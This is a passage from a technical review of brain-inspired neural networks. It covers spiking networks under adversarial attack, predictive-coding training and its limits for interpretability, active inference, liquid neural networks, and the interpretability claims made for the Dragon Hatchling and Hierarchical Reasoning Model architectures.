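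In Wang and colleagues' study, random input lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.7 to 71.8 percent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, made the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack adjustable by rounding each pixel randomly up or down to one of a chosen number of levels. With only the levels 0 and 1, the method is the same as Poisson encoding, and with very many levels the randomness disappears. For one adversarially trained network, random rounding raised accuracy under a 50-step attack from 14.1 to 20.8 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points. Without adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack rose only from 0 to 6.4 percent.

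Randomness also makes attacks harder to carry out properly, so some of its apparent benefit may not be real. When Bu and colleagues tested a network with random input, a repeated attack succeeded less often than a one-step attack (51.9 against 55.0 percent), which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Liu and colleagues' results contain a similar oddity. On one network with direct input, accuracy was 20.5 percent under a plain ten-step attack and 19.3 percent under a ten-step attack that adjusts its own step size. With random rounding, accuracy was 33.7 percent under the plain attack but 48.4 percent under the adjusting one, which was expected to be stronger. The random changes from one step to the next probably disrupted the adjustment. Popovic and colleagues had found that the apparent benefit of random noise in ordinary networks became a loss once the attacker averaged over enough draws.

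Random encoding is also much of the reason attacks computed on ordinary networks transfer poorly to spiking ones. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied an attacker who sees only a network's answers, trains an ordinary network to copy them, and computes adversarial examples on the copy. Examples meant to produce a particular wrong answer worked 54 percent less often on the spiking network than on an ordinary one with the same convolutional layers.

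To find the cause, Moshruba and Parsa showed the spiking network each image 25 times and recorded how often it gave its most frequent answer. The rate was 99.7 percent for handwritten digits but only 80.9 percent for CIFAR-10 photographs. When a network's answers vary for the same image, that limits how closely a copy can match it. On random noise images, copies agreed with the spiking network 38 percent less often than with the ordinary one, and correcting for the spiking network's inconsistency reduced the gap to 8 percent. When the attacker of a digit classifier queried each image five times and kept the most common answer, the targeted examples transferred to the spiking network as well as to the ordinary one.

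The protection therefore works against an attacker who queries the network only once, but it comes mostly from the random input rather than the spiking neurons, and an ordinary network could use random input too. The classifier also gives a different answer to the same photograph about one time in five, which is itself a reliability problem.

### Spiking and ordinary networks under the same attack

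A gradient-based attack can't work in exactly the same way on both kinds of network, because only spiking networks need surrogate gradients. Schmolli and colleagues therefore included an attack that doesn't use gradients. It tries changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack. They trained an ordinary network adversarially, removed 90 percent of its connections, and converted it into a spiking network with the same architecture. The spiking network then had 80 more rounds of adversarial training. Both networks received images directly, so random input didn't affect the results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent at ε = 8/255.

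| Attempts allowed per image | Ordinary | Spiking |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| 500 | 61.1 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| 5,000 | 32.7 | 36.3 |

The ordinary network led until the attacker had many attempts, after which the spiking network led. In a second pair of networks, with a different pattern of removed connections, the spiking network led by 5 points at 5,000 attempts. The late lead might reflect real robustness. It might also arise because small changes often leave all the spikes unchanged, so the attacker's search gets no feedback. The spiking network's extra training could also explain some of the lead.

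On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in more categories, the ordinary network was clearly more robust to attack. Before any connections were removed, the two networks had almost equal accuracy on unaltered images, 57.7 percent for the ordinary network and 58.0 for the spiking one. Under a ten-step gradient attack at ε = 2/255, accuracy fell to 39.6 percent for the ordinary network and 25.8 for the spiking one. The attack on the spiking network had more chances to succeed, because it tried several surrogates and counted any success. But inaccurate gradients can only make a network look more robust than it is, so the 14-point deficit is hard to explain as a flaw in the test. With the firing-rate attack of 2023 alone, the spiking network's accuracy would have appeared to fall only to 34.7 percent.

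Spiking object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture, do not resist attack either. *Fluently Lying* tested four of them with a ten-step attack. Three lost most or nearly all of their detections, as ordinary detectors do. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71 percent of its detections, but almost all were wrong. Its score on the usual accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. An ordinary detector on which EMS-YOLO's code is partly based lost 99.6 percent of its detections under the same attack.

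For a driver-assistance system, the spiking detector's failure could be the more dangerous one, because a monitor that counts the objects reported would detect a sudden drop but not a normal number of false objects. The pattern depends on the attack, though, and a stronger attack with 100 steps removed 89 percent of EMS-YOLO's detections and left an accuracy score of 0.056. *Fluently Lying* also found the pattern in only one detector, which differs from its non-spiking counterpart in other ways too, so it isn't yet clear that the spikes are the cause.

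## Predictive-coding networks: explicit errors and feedback, 1999 to 2026

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, and that many of its signals carry only the part that the prediction got wrong. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the theory its best-known form in 1999, in a model of the visual cortex. As *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory, feedback connections carry predictions from higher areas to lower ones, and forward connections carry the errors back up. The errors quickly correct each area's current estimate and, more slowly, adjust the connections.

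Errors in that model could be interpreted. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar gets longer, an effect called endstopping. Rao and Ballard argued that edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher area predicts a long bar well and a short one badly, and the neurons' response to the short bar signals the error. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) describes this as a cautious and indirect argument for predictive coding. Neuroscientists have since found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that appear to encode predictions or prediction errors.

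### How the network settles and learns

A predictive-coding network has two kinds of unit. A value unit holds an activity x, and the error unit beside it holds ε, the difference between x and the activity that a neighbouring layer predicted for it. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ εᵢ²

In the version used for classification, each layer predicts the next one, from the image up to the label. During training, researchers fix the first layer to the input and the last to the correct answer. The weights then stay constant while the activities in between move downhill on the energy until they settle. After that the activities stay constant, and each weight changes slightly to lower the energy further. For a chain of single units, where wᵢ is the weight leading into unit i, the rules are

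- change in activity xᵢ: proportional to −εᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ · εᵢ₊₁
- change in weight wᵢ: proportional to εᵢ · xᵢ₋₁

In a chain of three units, suppose both weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is 3. The middle unit starts at 1, as the input predicts, so its error is 0, the output error is 2 and the energy is 2. The output error pushes the middle unit up to 2, where the errors at the middle unit and the output are both 1. Their effects on the middle unit cancel, and the energy has fallen to 1. The first weight then changes in proportion to 1 × 1 and the second in proportion to 1 × 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.1 and 1.2, and the chain's output for the same input rises from 1 to 1.32.

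Both rules are local, because they use only quantities found at a unit and its neighbours. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works backwards from the final error through every layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, gives this dependence on distant layers as a main reason many researchers doubt that the brain uses backpropagation.

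### Do error units make a network easier to read?

Predictive-coding networks might be more transparent than ordinary ones because they have a unit beside every value that marks where something went wrong. But the published promises of transparency rest mostly on other parts of the theory. Rao and colleagues expect interpretable AI to come from giving large models actions, a hierarchy of reusable parts and a memory for episodes, though their article is a proposal without experiments. Advocates of active inference, a related theory discussed below, expect it to come from labelled causes. In *Exploring the Inner Workings and Internal Representations of Predictive Coding Networks*, Dizaji proposed using interpretability tools to compare these networks with ordinary ones, because the differences between their internal representations "are still unknown".

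The chain shows why the error units alone can't explain much about a classifier's decisions. When a classifier is in use, the right answer is unknown, so the last unit has no target. Without the target of 3, the middle unit and the output both settle at 1, and both errors are zero. In a standard classifier of any size, every activity likewise settles at its predicted value. The result is the same as an ordinary forward pass, in which each layer computes the next, and researchers normally test these networks this way. The error units therefore can't show why the network called a picture a cat, because they are all at zero. The rest is an ordinary network, whose neurons can respond to several unrelated things.

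Cardoni and Leroux (2025) applied this equivalence in *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*. They trained networks with backpropagation, then used predictive coding to adapt the same weights to altered images. On upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, a five-layer network reached 87.7 percent accuracy when adapted with predictive coding, compared with 87.2 percent when adapted with backpropagation.

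The errors are nonzero during training. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) recorded them in one network and found that the activity of the error units fell over time in every layer. *Error Highways* (2026) notes that the output error is the only signal that brings information about the target into a supervised network, so the recorded errors show how the correction from the label spreads through the layers. This could help someone debug the training, but backpropagation also computes an error signal for every unit at every step, and a researcher can save those signals too.

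The same reasoning applies to robustness. The Decoder's *Neuroscience-inspired method could prove crucial in the quest for brain-like AI* lists a lack of robustness among backpropagation's faults and presents predictive coding as a possible remedy. But the finished classifier runs an ordinary forward pass, and an attacker can use its gradients as usual, so predictive coding could make it more resistant only by finding better weights.

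The argument does not apply to Rao and Ballard's own model, because its predictions run the other way. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) describes this generative version, in which each layer predicts the layer below it, down to the image. The image stays fixed while the network is in use, so the errors need not fall to zero. Suppose a single hidden unit predicts the same brightness for two pixels. If both pixels are 2, the unit settles at 2 and there is no error. If they are 1 and 3, it still settles at 2, with errors of −1 and +1. A reader can see from these errors that the model does not account for the difference between the pixels.

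Such errors could help flag unfamiliar inputs. Innocenti notes that researchers can also fix any part of a generative network and let it fill in the rest, such as the hidden half of a picture or an image's label. As an explanation, though, the remaining error has the same limits as the reconstruction error of any network that reproduces its input. It shows what the model failed to explain, but not what the hidden units represent.

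### How close the training comes to backpropagation

Much of the theory since 2017 suggests that predictive coding will often lead to weights similar to an ordinary network's. If the weights were very different, the finished network might be more readable or robust.

In the chain, backpropagation multiplies the output error of 2 by the other weight and the input, which gives a signal of 2 for each weight. Predictive coding gave 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. The gap closes if the target only nudges the output instead of fixing it. The output y is then free, and the energy gains a small extra term, β · ½(3 − y)². Both errors now settle at

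ε = 2β ÷ (1 + 2β)

With β = 0.01, each error is 0.0196. The signals for the two weights, divided by β, are 1.96 and 2.00, and they approach 2 as β shrinks. Researchers call training with such small nudges equilibrium propagation.

Predictive coding can also approximate or reproduce backpropagation in other ways. According to Innocenti's history of the subject, Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that it approximates backpropagation in simple layered networks when the input has much more influence than the target. Others extended this to nearly any architecture, and a variant that changes each weight at a precisely timed step of the settling reproduces backpropagation exactly. In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) studied a version that keeps every prediction at its forward-pass value while the errors settle. In the chain, the output error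 then stays at 2 and the middle error grows to 2, where it balances the output error and matches backpropagation's signal.

These results hold only under special conditions, and standard predictive coding differs from backpropagation when those conditions aren't met. But they may be the conditions that work best in practice. In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026) tuned predictive-coding networks for accuracy on standard image tasks and report that this consistently led to settings that approximate backpropagation.

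### What settling first can do for learning

Song, Millidge and colleagues made the best case for the difference in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. In what they call prospective configuration, the network's activities first move to where they should be after learning, and the weights then change to keep them there. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, with an injured ear, it smells the salmon but hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

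In a small example network, the sight of the river (an input of 1) drives one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. The correct answers are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of backpropagation lowers the predicted sound from 1 to 0.81, but it also lowers the predicted smell to 0.90 because it weakens the shared first weight. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds, which creates a positive error at the smell unit. This error strengthens the smell's own weight and offsets most of the loss from the weaker shared weight, so the sound falls to 0.92 and the smell only to 0.99. Because predictive coding also changes the sound less, the fair comparison is the unwanted change in smell divided by the intended change in sound, which is about a half for backpropagation and a sixth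 for predictive coding.

Less interference of this kind should help an animal or a machine that learns from one example at a time, or learns one task after another. Song and colleagues reported faster learning and better results in such settings. Innocenti says that other work has not observed the advantages consistently, but his analysis helps explain when they might appear. For the three-unit chain with input x and target y, the energy after settling is

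½ (y − w₂w₁x)² ÷ (1 + w₂²)

The numerator is backpropagation's squared error, and the division changes the shape of the loss landscape. Backpropagation can get stuck for a long time near the point where both weights are zero. The new landscape falls away more steeply there, and Innocenti proved that plain gradient descent escapes faster with predictive coding. Near a solution the landscape is flatter, so small changes to the weights do less harm. This robustness to weight changes does not show that the network resists attacks that alter the input image.

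These benefits for learning may turn out to be the best reason to study predictive coding, but they don't make the trained network easier to interpret.

### Depth and scale

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple* (Pinchetti and colleagues, 2025) set common tests for the field and named scale as one of its main open problems. Deeper networks often did worse than shallower ones, the opposite of what happens with backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues repeated the tests and traced the problem to how the settling phase is simulated. At each step, an activity moves by only a fraction of the push on it, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The correction from the label passes back one layer per step and shrinks by that fraction each time. After eight layers at 0.1, or four at 0.01, it is a hundred million times smaller, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away when adding it to an ordinary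 number. The first layers may then never learn. The same kind of rounding hindered an attack on the saturated networks of 2017 by hiding their gradients.

Their remedy, ePC, adjusts the errors instead of the activities. The energy has the same minimum, but a change to any error now affects the output directly, so the correction reaches every layer at once. A 20-layer test network settled more than a hundred times faster. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with squared error. The standard result for the 18-layer network comes from Pinchetti and colleagues, because Goemaere and colleagues could not train that network stably in the standard way.

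| Layers | Standard predictive coding | ePC | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.67 | 88.70 | 88.58 |
| 7 | 77.79 | 88.98 | 88.94 |
| 9 | 76.40 | 88.80 | 90.04 |
| 18 | 53.74 | 92.17 | 92.36 |

ePC nearly closes the gap, with some exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the seven-layer network trained with a different objective reached 58.62 percent, against 65.14 for backpropagation. The method also gives up the locality that made predictive coding attractive as a model of the brain, since it computes the errors' gradients through the whole network with the same software that backpropagation uses. Goemaere and colleagues present it as a way to simulate future hardware that would settle physically.

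In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) kept the local rules and rescaled the signals between layers so that they neither die out nor explode. This let them train networks of up to 128 layers, which they say no local learning method had done before. The networks reached about 98 percent on handwritten digits and 89 percent on small pictures of clothing. Goemaere and colleagues did as well on both tasks with four-layer networks, so the experiment shows that such deep networks can be trained but gives little evidence about whether the depth is useful. Innocenti and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified linear network much wider than it is deep, their method computes the same gradients as backpropagation. The match held at the start of training and weakened later.

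In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier reported a convincing result at a realistic scale in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23 percent of test images, compared with 12.20 percent for the same architecture trained with backpropagation. The baseline is properly matched because they first tuned the settings that both methods share. Until then the largest test had been Tiny ImageNet, where Pinchetti and colleagues' network had a top-five error rate of 33.75 percent. The new result adds little to the case for transparency, because this network also classifies with an ordinary forward pass.

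### Loops that have to settle

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, avoided the problem of depth by joining the first and last hidden layers of a short network into a loop. Activity can go around the loop many times, so a few layers can act like many, while the correction from the label has to pass through only a few. Their best version scored 93.5 percent on CIFAR-10, slightly more than much larger predictive-coding networks.

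No single forward pass can replace the settling in this design, so half of the argument about transparency doesn't apply. The other half still does. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that if every step round the loop brings different states closer together, the network has exactly one resting state, where all errors are zero. The energy there is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to flag wrong answers.

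In their Sudoku experiment, for example, the looped network solved 68.2 percent of hard puzzles in one attempt. When they gave it 1,024 copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and kept its most confident answer, the score rose to 97.2 percent. They measured confidence from the output probabilities, not from the energy or the error units. Choosing answers this way gave a correct solution for almost every puzzle that the network solved in at least one copy.

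The time the loop took to settle was more revealing. Salvatori and Forasassi graded each puzzle by the number of rounds of simple deduction a reference program needs to solve it. The network took longer to solve harder puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.85. They write that it looks "as if the relaxation carried out the deductions one after the other". Hard puzzles might take longer for other reasons, so one could test that idea by checking whether the network fills in the cells in the same order as the program. A second version, which works in stages and feeds each answer into the next, was ten times smaller and more accurate, at 85.7 percent in one attempt and 99.3 percent with relabelling. However, its solving process was harder to follow, because its solving time correlated only weakly with difficulty (0.32).

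They also trained a small looped language model on 48 million tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 111, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens. The same loop scored 113 when trained with a more conventional method. The comparison did not include an ordinary transformer, and a model with 8.7 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

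### PredNet and the prediction of video

The 1999 model was built for still images. *Basic Mathematics of Predictive Coding*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains that the model processes one picture for many steps until it settles. Video suits the theory better because the next frame is never fully predictable, so errors persist while the network is in use.

In PredNet (2016), designed by Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, each layer predicts its own next input and passes only the error up to the layer above. After training on video from a car-mounted camera, PredNet predicted the next frame better than repeating the last one would have. A simple readout trained on the network's activity could also recover facts that nobody had labelled during the original training, such as how fast a computer-generated face was turning. The information was therefore present in the activity, but finding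 it took a separately trained readout, a post hoc tool that researchers also use on ordinary networks.

PredNet's errors are also harder to interpret than their name suggests. The designers trained the whole network with backpropagation, and the version that predicted frames best minimised only the pixel-level error. That training does not force the errors in higher layers to be small, so they may carry any information that helps predict pixels. In *PredNet and Predictive Coding: A Critical Review* (2020), Rane and colleagues assessed the design both as an implementation of the theory and as a video model, and concluded that it does not yet fully follow the principles of predictive coding. They extended it so that knowledge of the action in a video could guide its predictions top-down, which helped on synthetic data but not on harder real videos.

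### Feedback against noise and attack

Other researchers added feedback to ordinary image classifiers to make them more reliable. They reasoned that a network could reconstruct the image from its initial interpretation, compare the reconstruction with the input, and correct errors caused by noise.

Huang and colleagues (2020) built CNN-F, a convolutional network with generative feedback. It alternates between classifying the image and reconstructing its own earlier activity until the two are consistent. They reported that it was considerably more robust to adversarial attacks than the same kind of network without feedback. Choksi and colleagues (2021) released Predify, a software package that adds predictive feedback to an existing network. This feedback made two standard image classifiers more resistant to several kinds of image corruption and adversarial attack.

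The evidence on noise is stronger than the evidence on attacks. In a later study from the group behind Predify, Alamia and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to set the weight of the feedback. The procedure could have reduced that weight to zero if feedback were useless, but the weight increased as the images became noisier, and accuracy rose over successive rounds of feedback. A network with feedback also does more computation per image than its feedforward version, so a deeper ordinary network with the same computing budget would be a useful second baseline in such comparisons.

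Unlike noise, an attacker can plan for the feedback. The energy-based classifier JEM also corrected its input over repeated steps, but stronger attacks removed most of the protection this seemed to add. Feedback loops allow gradient masking in the same way. An evaluation would have to compute the gradient through every round of feedback, also test attack images generated with the network's feedback turned off, and count the network as failing on an image if either attack succeeds.

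### Active inference and the claim to explain itself

Active inference extends predictive coding from perception to action. An agent has a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it observes, and it chooses actions that it expects to keep its observations unsurprising. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory, and the company VERSES builds AI systems based on it.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, who all list the VERSES research lab among their affiliations, write in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", because anyone can inspect the agent's beliefs and how they change. The model's factors have explicit labels, so a person can read their contributions from its structure.

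For a small model this is true. Suppose an agent has to judge whether a door is open. It starts with a belief of 50 percent, and its model contains two more numbers: the chance of feeling a draught is 80 percent with the door open and 10 percent with it closed. When it feels a draught, its belief that the door is open rises to

0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

Every number in the calculation has a plain meaning, and anyone can work out what the agent would have believed if the draught had been less likely. But the model is readable because its designer decided that there was a door and named its states. If an agent has to learn its hidden causes from camera images, they come without labels, and someone has to find out what each one represents, which is the familiar problem of interpretability. A designer who attaches labels in advance still has to check that the learned factors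 match them, as with the concept bottleneck models described earlier.

Albarracin and colleagues also propose that an agent could report on its own reasoning, using a second level of the model that takes the first level's conclusions as input and draws inferences about them. The paper cites earlier work as proof of concept for self-reports but does not test the proposed architecture in an experiment. The reports could be convincing without being faithful to the agent's reasoning, since the second level may draw wrong inferences about the first. Researchers could check this by manually changing a belief at the first level and seeing whether the report changes to match.

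VERSES researchers have since built a more substantial system, *AXIOM* (2025), an agent that learns simple video games from their pixels. One part of its model divides the picture into objects, another sorts their movements into types such as falling, sliding and bouncing, and a third learns how objects affect one another and which events bring rewards. Someone inspecting the agent can therefore look for the component that handles bouncing, which is far more specific than anything in a list of error units. The agent is easier to inspect because its model separates objects and types of movement, a choice designers could also make without active inference.

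The benchmark introduced with AXIOM measures how well an agent plays after 10,000 interactions with a game, which tests how quickly the agent learns but not whether people can understand it. A direct test of readability would be to remove the component for bouncing and check whether the agent mispredicts bounces but still predicts falls and slides correctly.

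## Brain-inspired language and reasoning models, 2020 to 2026

Designers can make a network readable by dividing it into separate parts, as in AXIOM, or by keeping it tiny. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) took the second approach, with a nineteen-neuron controller that keeps a car in its lane. The brain-inspired language and reasoning models that followed have millions of parameters, so any claim that they are readable needs a basis other than small size.

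### Nineteen neurons at the wheel

The controller's wiring follows the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 numbers. These pass through twelve interneurons, then six command neurons, then one motor neuron that sets the steering. The connections use 253 synapses in total.

Each neuron is of a type that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues introduced the same year in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. Its state x changes according to

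dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here τ and A are trained constants, and f is a positive number that the network computes from the neuron's current input. The neuron's effective time constant is τ ÷ (1 + τf), so its speed changes with the input, which is what "liquid" refers to. If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the state fades with a time constant of 1 second. If the input raises f to 4, the neuron reacts five times as fast and settles at 0.8A.

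Lechner and colleagues tested the controller on a real car and reported that it handled noisy images better than much larger networks did. Heatmaps showed that the pixels influencing its output were mainly at the edges of the road and the horizon, and adding noise changed these maps less than the other networks' maps. They also plotted the activity of single neurons along the route.

A person could work through the nineteen neurons by hand, so this part comes close to Lipton's strict standard of simulatability. But its inputs are 32 unlabelled numbers from an ordinary convolutional network, which contains most of the trained weights. If the car mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the error probably arises in the convolutional network. The heatmaps that describe that network are post hoc.

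The evidence on reliability is better but limited. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained drones to fly to a target in a forest and then tested them in other seasons and surroundings. The liquid networks performed better under these changes than the other recurrent networks did. The tests covered unfamiliar scenes and noise but did not include deliberate attacks.

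Several of these researchers founded the company Liquid AI, which now makes language models. LFM2, released in July 2025, has sixteen blocks. Six use attention, as in a transformer. The other ten use short convolutions, which mix each token with its close neighbours and multiply the result by factors computed from the input. These factors are the only feature kept from the liquid neuron, whose input also controlled how it processed information. LFM2 doesn't use the differential equation, the worm's wiring or the small number of neurons. The 2020 evidence for auditability therefore doesn't apply to Liquid AI's language models, and understanding what they compute requires the same tools as for a transformer. The company promotes them mainly for their speed and low memory use on phones and laptops.

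### Dragon Hatchling: memory as changing synapses

The company Pathway makes a stronger claim for Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language model it published in September 2025. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) promises "inherent interpretability without sacrificing Transformer-like performance". Pathway says the interpretability of the model's attention "emerges from the architecture itself rather than from post-hoc explanation".

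BDH has far more neurons than a transformer of the same size has dimensions. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, each described by 768 trained numbers. Every neuron's output passes through a ReLU, so it is never negative, and only about 5 percent of the outputs are above zero for a given token. Kosowski and colleagues did not add a training penalty to produce this sparsity. Having so few active neurons makes it less necessary for each one to represent several unrelated things, but the design does not prevent it.

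The network also has two sets of connections. Training fixes the first set. The second starts at zero for each new text and changes as the model reads, which makes it the model's short-term memory. Leaving out a factor for the age of each token, the strength σ of the synapse between neurons i and j changes by

change in σ(i, j) = y(i) · x(j)

where y(i) is the activity of neuron i in one layer and x(j) the activity of neuron j in the next. This is a form of Hebbian learning, the old idea that neurons that fire together become more strongly connected. Suppose neuron i fires with strength 0.5 and then neuron j fires with strength 0.4. The synapse grows by 0.2. If neuron j later fires with strength 0.5, it sends 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 back towards neuron i, so the network partly recalls what came before.

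Hopfield's storage rule also adds up products of pairs of activities. When the current activity is x, the memory returns

Σ (xₘ · x) yₘ

summed over the earlier tokens m. Each earlier token counts in proportion to its overlap with the present one, so this is attention without the softmax. In a Hopfield network every stored pattern changes every weight. In BDH, if 5 percent of the neurons fire in each layer and do so independently, a token changes only about one synapse in 400. This is a real reason to expect the synapses to be easier to read than Hopfield's weights.

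However, the model that Pathway trains doesn't store these synapses. Pathway's *From attention to synapses* distinguishes an idealised graph, "the version with a clean neuron and synapse reading", from BDH-GPU, the practical form. BDH-GPU multiplies the table of synapses by a trained matrix and keeps only the product. In a model with 49,152 neurons, this compresses each neuron's 49,152 synapses into 256 numbers. Researchers can reconstruct the synapses from a record of the neurons' activity, but many different sets of synapse values would leave the model in the same state. A reconstructed synapse value therefore reflects the text the model has processed more directly than the information the model can still use.

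### The currency synapse

To find synapses that people could interpret, Kosowski and colleagues trained a model of this size on European Parliament proceedings in several languages. They then searched part of the synapse table for entries whose values differed between sentences that mentioned a concept and sentences that did not. One entry rose when the text mentioned a currency, and another when it named a country. The currency synapse rose for both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it was not tied to a single English word.

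They then had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currency. If one sentence is drawn at random from each group, the synapse is stronger for the currency sentence about 95 percent of the time. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴.

Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) calls this result "proof of interpretability even at small scales", and the company describes single-concept synapses as statistically verified. The test supports only the narrower claim that this synapse responds more to currency than to politics. A synapse that responded to anything about money, trade or numbers would also pass. A harder test would use sentences about budgets, banks and prices that name no currency. The synapse was also found by searching a very large table, so it provides little evidence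 about the other synapses. A more useful figure would be the share of randomly chosen active synapses to which people can assign a single meaning.

The paper's experiments do not compare BDH with a transformer examined by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, a tool applied after training, rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find single-concept features in ordinary language models. In its own comparison of architectures, the paper reports "evidence of monosemantic neurons for important concepts" in the transformer. A matched test would train a transformer of the same size on the same proceedings, find its best currency feature, and run the same 100 sentences through both models.

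The experiments also don't test what happens when a synapse is changed. Setting the currency synapse to zero might make the model mistranslate "livre sterling", or it might change nothing because thousands of other synapses carry the same information. The synapse is therefore a good indicator of the topic but has no demonstrated role in the translation. Pathway suggests that users could monitor synapses during a decision and intervene when a model starts to go wrong, which would require a synapse that affects the decision.

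Other results describe the network as a whole. Fewer neurons are active when the input is predictable. In a model that was given the same random eight-letter word eight times in a row, between 4 and 7.5 percent of one layer's neurons were active while it memorised the word, and about 2.5 percent during the repetitions. The share of active neurons could therefore serve as a rough signal of novelty. The trained connections also form clusters that the designers did not impose, but a map of the clusters doesn't show what each one computes.

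Kosowski and colleagues made one large intervention. They took two models, one trained further on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese, and joined them by putting their neurons side by side. Without more training, the joint model translated into English almost as well as the original two. Its prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.40 from French, compared with 0.36 for the French specialist. In the other direction, the loss rose from 0.31 to 0.77 and the output mixed Spanish, French and Portuguese, so each language did not stay within its own part of the joint model.

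### Does it match a transformer, and has anyone checked?

BDH's designers say it rivals the GPT-2 architecture, a transformer design from 2019, at 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In the translation test, which used models of 25 million to 800 million parameters, only an extended version, BDH-GPU′, matched the transformer at every size. This version adds gates and combines predictions from all the layers. The plain version also improved with size, and the designers say it generally compared well with the transformer.

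The baseline was fair in several respects, since all models had the same data and training schedule, and the designers tuned the transformer's regularisation separately at each size. But the training data was only 380 megabytes of text, which the models read about three times. At the larger sizes, the test therefore shows mostly how well the designs learn from scarce data, and it provides little evidence about large models trained on trillions of tokens. The currency synapse came from a model of about 38 million parameters, and the paper does not show readable synapses in any model near the largest size tested.

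Outside tests have added little evidence. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* is presented as an independent replication and reports a lower loss for BDH than for four other designs. It misstates the original paper's title, and its BDH models did not improve with size, with losses on one graphics card of 2.60 at 25 million parameters, 2.61 at 50 million and 2.74 at 100 million. The other designs had losses between 3.2 and 3.5. Kosowski and colleagues give a lower loss, about 2.4, for a model that predicts each letter only from the one before. All the networks in the replication had evidently barely begun to learn, so their ranking is weak evidence about the designs.

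The same developer later trained a 25-million-parameter BDH on Polish text and reached a loss of 1.41, according to CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026). This confirms that outsiders can train the published design. Both projects measured only loss, so neither tested whether the synapses are readable. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, the team said it planned to release notebooks with the synapse experiments, which would make it much easier to check readability independently.

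Pathway's next model is less open to inspection. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) combine the changing memory with a second stage that works on an answer in repeated internal steps that it does not put into words. They tested the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. It solved 29.5 percent of the puzzles, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 per puzzle. This was a record for accuracy at that price, though many larger systems score higher.

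The exact update rules and dimensions are proprietary. Two co-authors from outside the company confirmed the score by checking the model's answers, but without access to the weights they could not inspect its synapses. The paper's analysis also concerns the model's behaviour. For example, the model sorted bars by height almost perfectly when there were up to five, but got only 1 of 24 outputs right when there were eight. On a related set of 160 puzzles with three test grids each, it solved all three grids for 95 puzzles and only one or two for another 52. Engdahl and colleagues take the partial successes as evidence that the model does not apply a rule consistently. The experiments are informative, but they treat the model as a black box and could be run on any system.

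### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence proposed another brain-inspired puzzle solver in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Higher areas of the cortex tend to integrate information over longer periods than lower ones. Their model, HRM, imitates this with two transformer modules. A slow high-level module is meant to make abstract plans, and a fast low-level module is meant to work out the details. Each has a state, z_H or z_L, and one cycle consists of

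- several low-level updates: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + input)
- one high-level update: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The model repeats these cycles up to a set limit, then produces its answer from z_H. Like Kona, the energy-based reasoner, it works with lists of numbers rather than words.

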